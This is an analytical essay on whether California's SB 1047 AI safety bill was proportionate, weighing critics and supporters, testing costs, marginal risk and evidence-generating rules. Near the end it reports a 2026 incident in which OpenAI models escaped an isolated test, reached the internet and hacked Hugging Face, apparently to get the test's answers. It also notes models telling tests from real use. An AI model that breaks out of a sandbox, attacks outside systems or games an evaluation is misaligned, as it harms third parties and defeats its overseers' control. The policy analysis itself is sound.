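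In everyday speech, "proportionate" means "not excessive", and people usually judge it by comparing the rule with the danger. The legal test is stricter in one respect, because a rule has to pass all three steps, so a rule that achieves nothing fails even if its burden is small. The test is more lenient in another respect, because a rule fails on balance only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit, and courts leave regulators some discretion over complex technical judgements. A burdensome rule can therefore pass if no less burdensome rule would prevent a serious harm.

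The researchers who argued about SB 1047 used proportionality in its everyday sense. Supporters called the bill "light-touch", and Li called it "overly and arbitrarily restrictive". No California court would have applied the European test to the bill, but the test's three steps still distinguish complaints that the word "excessive" combines.

### One testing requirement, step by step

Mougan and colleagues consider the risk that a criminal uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. If the Commission wanted a developer to test for this, the developer could use any of three existing tests. Each puts the model in a controlled environment and lets it try repeatedly to find and exploit flaws, but the tests differ in how much help the model gets and how much work they take. The paper gives no figures, so it compares their benefits and burdens only in relative terms.

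| Test | What the model faces | Benefit (information) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Short pieces of code with planted flaws | Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger | Low: self-contained, cheap to set up and run |
| BountyBench | A range of tasks closer to a security expert's work | Shows how far a model gets and where it fails | Higher: several systems to set up, more computation |
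| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws, from discovery to attack | The most realistic and statistically reliable of the three | Apparently the highest |

A test is suitable if its result gives the regulator enough information about the danger. It should resemble real conditions, pick up meaningful differences in ability, relate to the specific danger and follow sound measurement practice. A test that every model passes is a poor choice because it can no longer show which models are stronger. All three tests are arguably suitable here, although none covers other kinds of attack, such as code-breaking.

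To assess necessity, the regulator compares the tests with one another. If two were equally informative, the developer would have to run only the cheaper one. Here, each test can provide some level of information more cheaply than the other two, so none is redundant. Economists call such a set a Pareto frontier, where getting more information always costs more. Real comparisons are messier because one test may be more realistic but less reliable than another, and the regulator then has to judge which difference matters.

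To assess balance, the regulator weighs the information a test provides against its cost. It could begin with HonestCyberEval, which points the model to the faulty code. A model that can't exploit a flaw with this hint is unlikely to do so without it, so the developer could reasonably stop there. If the model succeeds, the regulator still knows little about real attacks, and BountyBench or CyberGym becomes worth the extra cost. The developer's size also matters, because the same cost is a heavier burden for a small firm. A burden counts for less if developers bring it on themselves, for example by leaving too little time before a launch. The precautionary principle in EU law strengthens the case for further testing until the regulator is confident in its estimate of the risk.

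Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by the lack of a common unit for information and burden, so two careful regulators could agree on every fact and still choose different tests.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond the risk from existing tools. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals have a 2 per cent chance each year of carrying out a $500 million cyberattack with existing tools and a 3 per cent chance with a new model. The expected damage is $10 million a year without the model and $15 million with it, so the marginal risk is $5 million a year. Even a rule that kept the model away from every criminal could prevent only that much expected damage.

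Marginal risk therefore limits how suitable a restriction can be. If a model adds nothing to what criminals can already do with a search engine, restricting it makes nobody safer, and the rule is unsuitable whatever burden it imposes.

The drafters of SB 1047 wrote this idea into the bill. An early version counted an ability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final version excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* why the words "ordinary person" matter. An expert might assemble a bioweapon recipe from obscure virology papers, but most people could not, so a model that did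 it for them would add to the risk.

The result also depends on what counts as an existing tool. If a developer could use a rival's equally capable model as the comparison, each new release would appear to add no risk, even if the releases together made attacks much easier. The drafters prevented this by counting only information available from sources "other than a covered model".

### Resilience as the less restrictive means

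Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* makes the most developed case for strengthening society's defences instead of restricting models. One of its examples is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a thief. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the theft whichever model wrote the message.

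Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions would hold. Even if they did, only a few companies would have powerful models, and a single failure or theft at one of them could do great damage while everyone else had weaker tools for defence.

Restrictions fail the necessity part of a proportionality test if better defences would prevent as much harm and leave developers freer. Defences could plausibly achieve this against cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. This is less plausible for biological weapons, since an engineered virus could spread before anyone had a vaccine. Governments can also combine defences with restrictions, and better defences make a restriction unnecessary only if they are good enough on their own.

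Resilience also shifts costs from developers, who would pay little, to the hospitals, water companies and taxpayers that would pay for the defences. Mougan and colleagues count mainly the burden on developers and their users, so a regulator who applied their method to this choice could easily underestimate what resilience costs everyone else.

The essay appeared in 2025, after the veto of SB 1047. Its argument counts against the bill's limits on releasing a model, but Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting and transparency, both of which the bill required.

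### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. That August, the Assembly passed it 49 to 15 (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave its final approval 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, quoted in *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (Pillay and Booth, 2024), said that no system that existed in June 2024 met both conditions. A company that fine-tuned, or trained further, someone else's covered model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027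 a state agency could have changed the computation figures, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. The term also covered other harms of similar gravity.

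- **Before training:** protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety protocol describing how they would test it and when they would shut it down.
- **Before commercial or public use:** assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, they could not release the model.
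- **Every year:** review the protocol and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor to check compliance.
- **After a safety incident:** report it to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, and it required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model. The smallest cluster the bill covered could perform 10^20 operations a second, so it would have taken about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

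The liability rules were narrower than much of the debate suggested. If a developer had spent $200 million on computing to train a model, and a criminal had used the model to shut down a power grid, causing $700 million in damage, the attorney general would have had to show both that the model materially enabled the attack and that the developer had not taken reasonable care. The first claim would have failed if the criminal had used only instructions that an ordinary person could find online. On the second, a court would have judged the developer partly by comparing its safety protocol with those of similar developers. A developer that had taken reasonable care would have owed nothing under the bill, however large the damage. If the attorney general had proved both claims, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the computing cost ($20 million) for a first violation and 30 per cent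 ($60 million) for a later one, and the court could have added damages.

### How the amendments changed it

Wiener amended the bill several times, and the largest set of changes came on 15 August 2024, two weeks before the final votes. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought these changes weakened the bill while improving its chances in the Assembly.

| Subject | Before 15 August | Final bill |
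|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
| Compliance statement | Signed under penalty of perjury | No new criminal penalty |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent spending threshold | No duties below $10 million |
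| Publicly available information | Excluded, without saying who could find it | Excluded only if an ordinary person could find it |
| Safety protocols and audits | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions |

Most of the changes reduced the burden on developers, but the last two made the bill stricter. The attorney general could still ask a court for an order against a developer before any harm occurred, so the bill did not become a pure liability law.

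The bill was amended during the debate, so the date of each criticism matters. Li's article appeared on 6 August and the letter by Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell on 7 August, both before the largest amendments. Ng, writing in TIME after the Assembly vote, acknowledged that removing the perjury penalty and adding dollar thresholds had made the bill "less bad".

### Whether the bill would have made people safer

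Ng based his case against the bill on his distinction between the uses of AI and the underlying technology. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) credits Narayanan and Kapoor with the point that safety is a property of applications, not models. He had already drawn the distinction between uses and technology in a written statement to senators, which gave medical devices and loan underwriting as applications that governments could regulate. In the newsletter *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*, he argued that because the bill regulated models, it "would fail to make AI meaningfully safer".

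This argument contains a claim about where harm arises and a forecast about the bill. The claim about harm is right for most everyday uses. For example, a model that suggests loan terms does harm only when a bank relies on it. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a counterexample, because it happened during testing and not in an application built with the model. Ng wrote that harm "almost always" comes from applications, so one case doesn't refute him, but it is the kind of case the bill was about. The comparison with an electric motor also overlooks that a model, unlike a motor, can seek out harmful uses on its own.

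Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can check the forecast directly, and the break-in gives only mixed evidence about what the bill would have done. The bill's ban on using a dangerous model exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", so it might not have applied to agents in a test. The duties to prevent misuse, be able to shut the model down and take reasonable care would have applied if the model was large enough. OpenAI might also have had to report the incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 normally allows. The bill would probably have made information available sooner, but it might not have prevented the attack.

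Ng also wrote that no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse its model, which is true, but the bill did not require a guarantee. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes a line in the bill's earlier text stating that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty", and the later standard of reasonable care was lower still. The article openly favours the bill, but the quotation is easy to check. Ng's point is stronger when applied to safeguards. He noted that users regularly trick models into giving harmful answers and that anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. If no known safeguard works reliably, a duty to install them protects people less than it seems to, and most of the bill's effect would have come from its ban on release.

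Li's *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* (2024) raised a different objection, that the bill did not address harms such as bias and deepfakes. This was accurate, but whether a rule is suitable depends on its aim, and the bill aimed to prevent catastrophes. Her objection therefore expresses a view about which harms deserve priority. Wiener answered that other California bills dealt with those harms and that "you can't do everything in one bill", as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*.

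LeCun doubted that there was much danger to prevent. According to VentureBeat, he wrote in September 2024 that many supporters of the bill had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do because they underestimated how difficult the next steps would be. He was responding to Hinton's endorsement of a letter in which more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies warned of easier access to biological weapons and of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

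LeCun's forecast about progress has held up poorly. Within a year, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which most forecasters had thought unlikely, and the Hugging Face break-in followed in 2026. His forecast about danger has held up better, since no publicly known incident comes close to meeting the bill's definition of critical harm.

Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lessig made the opposite forecast. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they said they were confident that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing, and that some might emerge within years. They also predicted that dropping the bill's basic measures would look like a mistake "within a year", once more capable systems came out. More capable systems did come out in that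 time, but by August 2025 no catastrophe had shown that the veto was a mistake. The Hugging Face incident came almost two years after the letter, and opponents of the bill can reasonably reply that it caused no critical harm.

Bengio and colleagues also made a weak argument in the letter, that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. If the risks were not real, companies would have no catastrophes to be liable for, but they would still have to pay for audits, testing and legal advice.

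Researchers who agreed with LeCun about capabilities did not all oppose the bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that current methods will lead to human-level AI, supported it. He signed *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* by Russell, Yu and colleagues (2024), whose signatories said they disagreed with one another about which risks mattered most.

### Whether a lighter rule would have done the same

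Ng's proposal to regulate applications is also an argument about necessity, because such rules would leave model developers much freer. Russell and colleagues replied by asking what the application is when a criminal who ignores the law uses a model to cause massive damage. A rule on medical devices or loan software would not reach that person, and criminal law would apply only after the damage was done. For harm from businesses that obey the law, Ng's alternative may well be as effective as the bill and less restrictive. It would probably be less effective against the harms the bill lists, and those who want a less restrictive substitute would do better with Narayanan and Kapoor's defences.

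Li argued that the bill would unduly punish developers because it held the original developer liable for misuse as well as the person responsible. This left out the conditions in the final text, which required that the developer had failed to take reasonable care and that the model had materially enabled a harm on the bill's list. Her forecast that developers would "act defensively" is more plausible, since "reasonable care" is vague and companies tend to be cautious about vague duties. Ng similarly predicted that developers would hire "armies of lawyers". Neither prediction has been tested, because the bill never took effect.

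She also feared that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its creator could delete. But the bill required developers to be able to shut down only models under their own control, which exempted copies that others had downloaded. Pillay and Booth reported that this exemption was already in the bill when she wrote. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, pointed it out to her, and so did Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. Legislators nevertheless left the shutdown requirement out of SB 53 the next year. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut a model down. This was a lighter measure, although the Hugging Face break-in has since made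 the ability to stop a model quickly look more valuable.

Opponents also proposed that Congress should act instead of a state. OpenAI argued that threats such as the spread of weapons were a matter for federal law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Some supporters also preferred federal action, including Bengio, who wrote that he would rather see strong federal rules but that Congress was gridlocked. A federal law would spare companies from conflicting state rules, and SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it. The two sides disagreed about whether Congress would pass such a law. The supporters' forecast that it would not has been correct so far. More than two years later, Congress had still not passed one, so federal legislation has not been an equally effective alternative to the bill.

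Large developers had voluntarily promised, at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to test their models for severe risks. The bill's supporters argued that it would cost companies little, since they had already promised to do most of what it required, but also that a law was needed because companies could break their promises. These arguments weaken each other to some extent, because a law that requires what companies already do brings little benefit. The bill's benefit would have come mainly from restraining companies that would otherwise later cut corners under competitive pressure. That is a forecast of how companies would behave, and critics who trust the promises more than Bengio does can reasonably expect a smaller benefit.

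### Whether the burden was worth it

Li wrote that the bill would harm "little tech", academia and the public sector most. For small companies, this claim conflicts with the bill's thresholds, since no ordinary start-up spends $100 million on computing for one model. Start-ups could still suffer indirectly. In a passage that Lovely quotes, LeCun wrote, "Without open-source AI, there is no AI start-up ecosystem", and concluded that "AI start-ups will just die". His argument requires that the bill discourage large companies from releasing open models, that those models be hard to replace, and that start-ups depend on them. The first condition is plausible, but the other two are far from certain, because few start-ups depend on models of the size the bill covered, and smaller open models would have remained outside it.

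SB 53 has neither SB 1047's shutdown requirement nor its ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, so the success of start-ups under SB 53 would not test LeCun's forecast about SB 1047.

Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold in 2024, but she worried that universities would come under the bill if governments invested much more in public-sector AI. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, made a similar point to Goldman, saying that public bodies, charities or groups of researchers, as well as companies, might train covered models. These conditional forecasts were reasonable objections to a rule based only on training cost, and SB 53 partly addresses them by reserving its heaviest duties for developers above its revenue threshold.

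She called the threshold itself arbitrary. Every threshold is arbitrary to some degree, and the survey by Schuett and colleagues shows how divided specialists are about training compute. The legislature still kept the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53. Critics rarely mentioned one effect of SB 1047's requirement that a model also cost more than $100 million. As computing got cheaper, a developer would have needed more operations to reach that cost. This protected smaller developers, but it would also have exempted a dangerous model that someone trained cheaply.

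The most serious dispute about proportionality concerned large open models. Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said in the school's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that a company cannot track what others do to code it has released, and that compliance would remain a significant burden despite the amendments. Supporters largely accepted that the bill might discourage some releases. Russell and colleagues wrote that developers might "think more carefully" before releasing a model and that this "would not be a bad thing". Bengio wrote that compliance would not be trivial for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He pointed to an existing open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images, in breach of the developer's terms, and noted that nobody could withdraw it.

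Both sides therefore expected fewer open releases of the largest models, but they disagreed about how much that mattered. Li argued that students learn from open models and that universities rely on them to keep up with industry. Ng added that outside researchers need them to find safety problems, so having fewer could make AI less safe. Bengio thought caution before a release was justified because a release cannot be undone. Evidence could help show how much safety research needs the very largest open models, but how to weigh access against irreversible mistakes is a matter of values.

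Several of these people had interests in the outcome. Li's company had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned hardest against the bill, and LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed it. According to a note on Bengio's article, Wiener's office helped arrange it. These connections are a reason to check their claims against the bill's text, which anyone can do. They matter more for the forecasts, where readers have to rely on the writer's judgement.

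Bengio and colleagues called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Most of the facts they gave in support were accurate. The bill had no licensing system, did not require permission before training or release, and did not make companies strictly liable, meaning liable even when they had been careful. They described it as relying on companies' own assessments of risk, which was correct for the decision to release a model but left out the annual outside audit the bill required. They also called it less restrictive than the EU's rules. This is fair in that the EU's threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but the EU's duties for general-purpose models include neither a yearly outside audit nor a shutdown capability.

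Calling the bill's duties a "bare minimum" is a value judgement that depends on how large the danger is. Self-assessment with a penalty afterwards is a weak response to someone who expects catastrophic misuse within a few years, and a pointless expense to someone who shares LeCun's view of the technology. Lemley accepted that the sponsors were trying to reduce a real risk, but said he was "just not sure the benefits are worth the costs". Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then concluded that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, according to VentureBeat. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill as too broad and turned to Li for advice on new guardrails, Fortune (2024) reported. None of them published an estimate of the benefits or the costs.

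## How much evidence should come before regulation

Many of the arguments over SB 1047 were forecasts that nobody could check in 2024, and some researchers concluded that California was legislating too early. Days before Newsom vetoed the bill, seventeen of them, including Bommasani, Arora, Li and Narayanan, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that, as a general principle, a government should have strong evidence of a risk before it adopts "highly committal policy" to deal with it. Critics replied that a government that waits for strong evidence may never get it, because companies hold much of it and have little reason to hand it over.

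### The case for a high bar

Bommasani and colleagues do not define "highly committal", but the phrase presumably covers laws that are costly or hard to undo, such as a licensing system or a ban on releasing certain models. They argue that a legislature that misunderstands a risk can easily do more harm than good. They also objected to the training-compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, because they saw "no solid evidence behind these numbers".

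They described their approach as a third way between strong rules against extreme risks and no rules at all. They thought that much more powerful and risky models would probably appear soon, and they wanted an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real-world harm. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible developments with possible responses. If tests showed that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, for example, the blueprint would already list candidate rules. Researchers who disagree about whether this will ever happen could still agree on what to do if it did.

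In July 2025 all seventeen, with three new co-authors, developed the argument in the journal Science. They began with how the definition of evidence differs between fields. Health officials usually mean randomised trials or observational data, while economic officials also rely on theory and forecasts. Nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe, so the medical standard would exclude most of what researchers know about the worst AI risks, while the economic standard would admit much of it. The group did not choose between the two standards, but asked for evidence that is credible and helps officials decide what to do. They also noted that AI has no equivalent of the systems medicine uses to grade studies.

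They also sorted risks by the strength of the evidence, following the first International AI Safety Report, a review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) updates that review with research from before December 2025.

| Risk | Evidence in July 2025 | Evidence in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake intimate images | Harm already occurring | Harm well documented, but little systematic data on how common or severe it is |
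| Cyberattacks | Partial | Criminal and state-linked groups already use AI; unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological weapons | Partial | Several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices |
| Job losses | Partial | No effect on overall employment; some signs of lower demand for early-career workers |
| Loss of control | Partial | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving in relevant areas |

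The evidence for the risks in the top row would meet almost any standard. Evidence about future abilities matters most for the bottom row. It comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory, which helps explain why experts' estimates differ so much. A risk can also move up the scale. By February 2026, for example, Bengio and colleagues counted cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the problems with "robust empirical evidence".

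More burdensome commitments need more evidence because mistakes about them do more harm. A needless disclosure rule wastes some staff time, whereas a needless ban on a model takes it away from everyone who would have used it well. By the same reasoning, the larger the harm a rule might prevent, the weaker the evidence that can justify it, though Bommasani and colleagues wrote less about this.

### Who produces the evidence

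In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that policy needs evidence but argue that the evidence available at any moment is a skewed sample, so a legislature that acts only on what researchers have already shown will keep neglecting the same kinds of risk.

Part of the skew comes from who does the research. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at that year's NeurIPS conference. Casper and colleagues also cite Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the academic computer scientists they examined had worked for big technology companies or taken money from them.

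Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A developer can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but the same model may still associate groups with subtler stereotypes. Unprecedented disasters are the hardest to measure. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

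Casper and colleagues argue that industries have historically used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, citing tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". They also print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess the sources. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress to Newsom about AI regulation.

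The quotations sound alike, but the evidence behind them differs. By 1965 researchers had years of data on smokers' deaths, and the tobacco industry disputed what the data showed. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so a person who calls the evidence thin may be right. The comparison is fairer for what AI companies know about their own systems, because they, like tobacco companies, may have evidence that outsiders can't see. Li, Narayanan and their co-authors accepted part of the point in Science, citing tobacco and fossil-fuel companies as industries that had exploited uncertainty or misled the public.

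Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 2024 paper's seventeen authors had undisclosed company ties. Li had co-founded World Labs, for instance, and Joelle Pineau was vice-president of AI research at Meta. In October 2024 the authors added a general note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, and in Science they listed company posts individually. Readers need that information to decide how far to trust the authors' judgement, but it doesn't show whether the argument is sound.

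### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since governments come to understand the risk through documents, outside assessments and incident reports. Such process rules are evidence-generating policy, meaning that their main effect is to produce information for later decisions.

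Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that governments could adopt without first settling which risks are real. Governments would set up institutes to study AI systems. Developers would register their frontier models, assess the risks and let an independent party assess them too. They would also document their plans for reducing the risks, their security, their computing power and their shutdown procedures. Authorities would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare one developer's documents with another's, much as SB 1047 would have let them compare safety protocols. Developers would also monitor released systems, label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. In February 2025, by their count, the EU had nine of these measures fully in place and the United States had one. California's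 SB 53 has since added several, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

They argue that the documents have to be compulsory because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. They quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a later lawsuit, and point to *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which Ford lost partly because of its internal communications.

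The line between the two kinds of rule is less clear than this suggests. If a court can compare one developer's plan with its rivals', developers will tend to copy the more cautious plans. Casper and colleagues welcome that effect, but a company could fairly call it indirect substantive regulation.

Compulsory tests can also produce misleading evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They add that test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. An official who trusts a misleadingly clean result could be worse informed than one who has no result.

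In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues mostly called for research, and Casper and colleagues criticised them for saying little about what governments should require. Five months after that criticism, Bommasani's group published a Science article that resolved much of the disagreement. It recommended that governments protect outsiders who test models in good faith, track harms after release, and require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. Both sides therefore want more disclosure, more outside scrutiny and better data on incidents, and both accept that weak evidence can justify holding back a costly restriction. They still disagree about how much governments should compel companies to do. For example, Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require independent risk assessments, while the Science group would give companies incentives to test models before release.

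Some people who do not favour strict regulation also support rules that generate evidence. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball, who later joined the Trump administration's Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help officials and the public understand the risks. They would impose duties on large developers, identified for instance by their yearly spending on AI research, rather than on individual models above a compute threshold, because such a threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, so a rule with that trigger would have produced no evidence about it.

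### The evidence dilemma in figures

Cheap reporting rules are easier to decide on than expensive rules that might prevent a disaster. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report recommends no particular policy, so it doesn't identify which mistake is worse.

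In 2025, several developers faced a version of the dilemma when they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They added safeguards before releasing the models, without waiting for proof of danger. They acted on much less evidence than Bommasani and colleagues require for costly laws, but adding safeguards to one's own product is also a much smaller commitment.

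How likely a harm must be to justify a rule depends on what is at stake. Suppose a rule costs C and reduces the chance of a loss L by a share r. If the chance of the loss without the rule is p, the rule prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. The rule is worth having when that amount exceeds C, that is, when p exceeds C/(r × L).

The figures in this example are invented. The rule costs $1 billion, it reduces the chance of the loss by 20 per cent, and the loss would be $1 trillion. r × L is therefore $200 billion, and the break-even chance is 1/200, or 0.5 per cent. Maya, an expert who puts the chance of the loss at 0.1 per cent, expects the rule to prevent $200 million of damage and opposes it. Jonas, who puts the chance at 10 per cent, expects it to prevent $20 billion of damage and supports it. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Halving the cost would not reconcile them, because the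 break-even chance would only fall to 0.25 per cent, which is still above Maya's estimate. She would support the rule if it cost less than $200 million.

The estimate of r matters as much as the estimate of p. If the rule reduced the chance of the loss by only 1 per cent, the break-even chance would rise to 10 per cent, and even Jonas would be indifferent. So Ng's doubt that any safeguard works reliably was a serious objection to SB 1047, even for people who shared Hinton's fears.

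Suppose regulators could also adopt a reporting rule that costs $50 million. It prevents nothing directly, but within a year it shows for certain whether the loss is coming, and the loss cannot happen before then. Maya sees a 0.1 per cent chance that the reports reveal a real danger. If they do, the safety rule becomes worth $199 billion ($200 billion of prevented loss, minus its cost). The reports are therefore worth 0.1 per cent of $199 billion to her, or $199 million, about four times their cost. Jonas sees a 90 per cent chance that no loss is coming, in which case the reports avoid $1 billion of spending on the safety rule. That saving is worth $900 million to him. Both should therefore vote for the reports, even though they disagree about the safety rule.

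Real reports would be less reliable. If they revealed a real danger only half the time and never raised a false alarm, Maya would still value them at about $100 million. Jonas would not pay for them, because information is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. If the reports showed nothing, his estimate would drop from 10 per cent to about 5, which is still ten times the break-even chance, so he would still want the safety rule. This may be one reason why people who expect a catastrophe hear a call for more evidence as a call for delay.

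**When the rule is hard to reverse.** If researchers will settle the question within a year but lawmakers cannot repeal the safety rule for ten years, the rule costs $10 billion instead of $1 billion, and the break-even chance rises from 0.5 to 5 per cent. An expert who puts the chance at 1 per cent would accept the rule with a one-year expiry date but refuse the ten-year version. Irreversibility can also count against waiting. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, and if the danger became uncontrollable during the year of study, the research would come too late to help.

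### Whether anyone knows the probability

The calculation needs a figure for p, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has one. In a passage from their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted by Casper and colleagues, they write that "the whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful", because forecasters have no past data to calibrate their predictions against. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of many houses, but no such records exist for AI systems that exceed human abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose the precautionary principle here, and think policymakers should avoid commitments that rest on speculative estimates.

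The surveys and forecasting exercises support much of this, since estimates of AI risk shifted with the wording of a question and barely converged after weeks of argument. The calculation also relies heavily on an unreliable probability when the loss is very large. If L is $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, the break-even chance in the example falls to 0.005 per cent and Maya supports the rule too. An advocate can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster, unless somebody can say whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

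One reply is that a government acts on an implicit estimate of the chance even if it declines to state a number. A legislature that rejects the hypothetical rule because of its cost is acting as if the chance were below 0.5 per cent, even if no member has thought about it. That is true, but Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a made-up figure also does harm, because officials may defer to it as though somebody had measured it.

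Casper and colleagues reply by quoting the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage from global warming and damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected either, and how the predictions prompted people to look. Past data on a disaster are therefore not always necessary. Those scientists, however, worked from physics and chemistry they understood fairly well, while AI researchers have no comparably strong theory of what more capable systems will do.

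The most useful reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is that a decision maker does not need to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below the break-even chance. For a cheap rule, that chance is so low that a sceptic's and a pessimist's estimates can both exceed it, so the quality of the estimates hardly matters. For an expensive rule, it falls in the middle of the range over which experts disagree, and the objection is strong. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for reporting rules over restrictions.

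### Two readings of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running two of its models, one of them unreleased, through a cybersecurity test designed by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The company had reduced the models' safeguards and told them to act as attackers. The test was supposed to run in isolation, but the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*.

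Many security specialists share LeCun's view that bad engineering and poor oversight caused the break-in. In Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), Jake Williams calls it a huge failure of control by OpenAI, and Martin Boone says that an isolated test environment should have no physical connection to the internet. In CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also blames engineers' mistakes.

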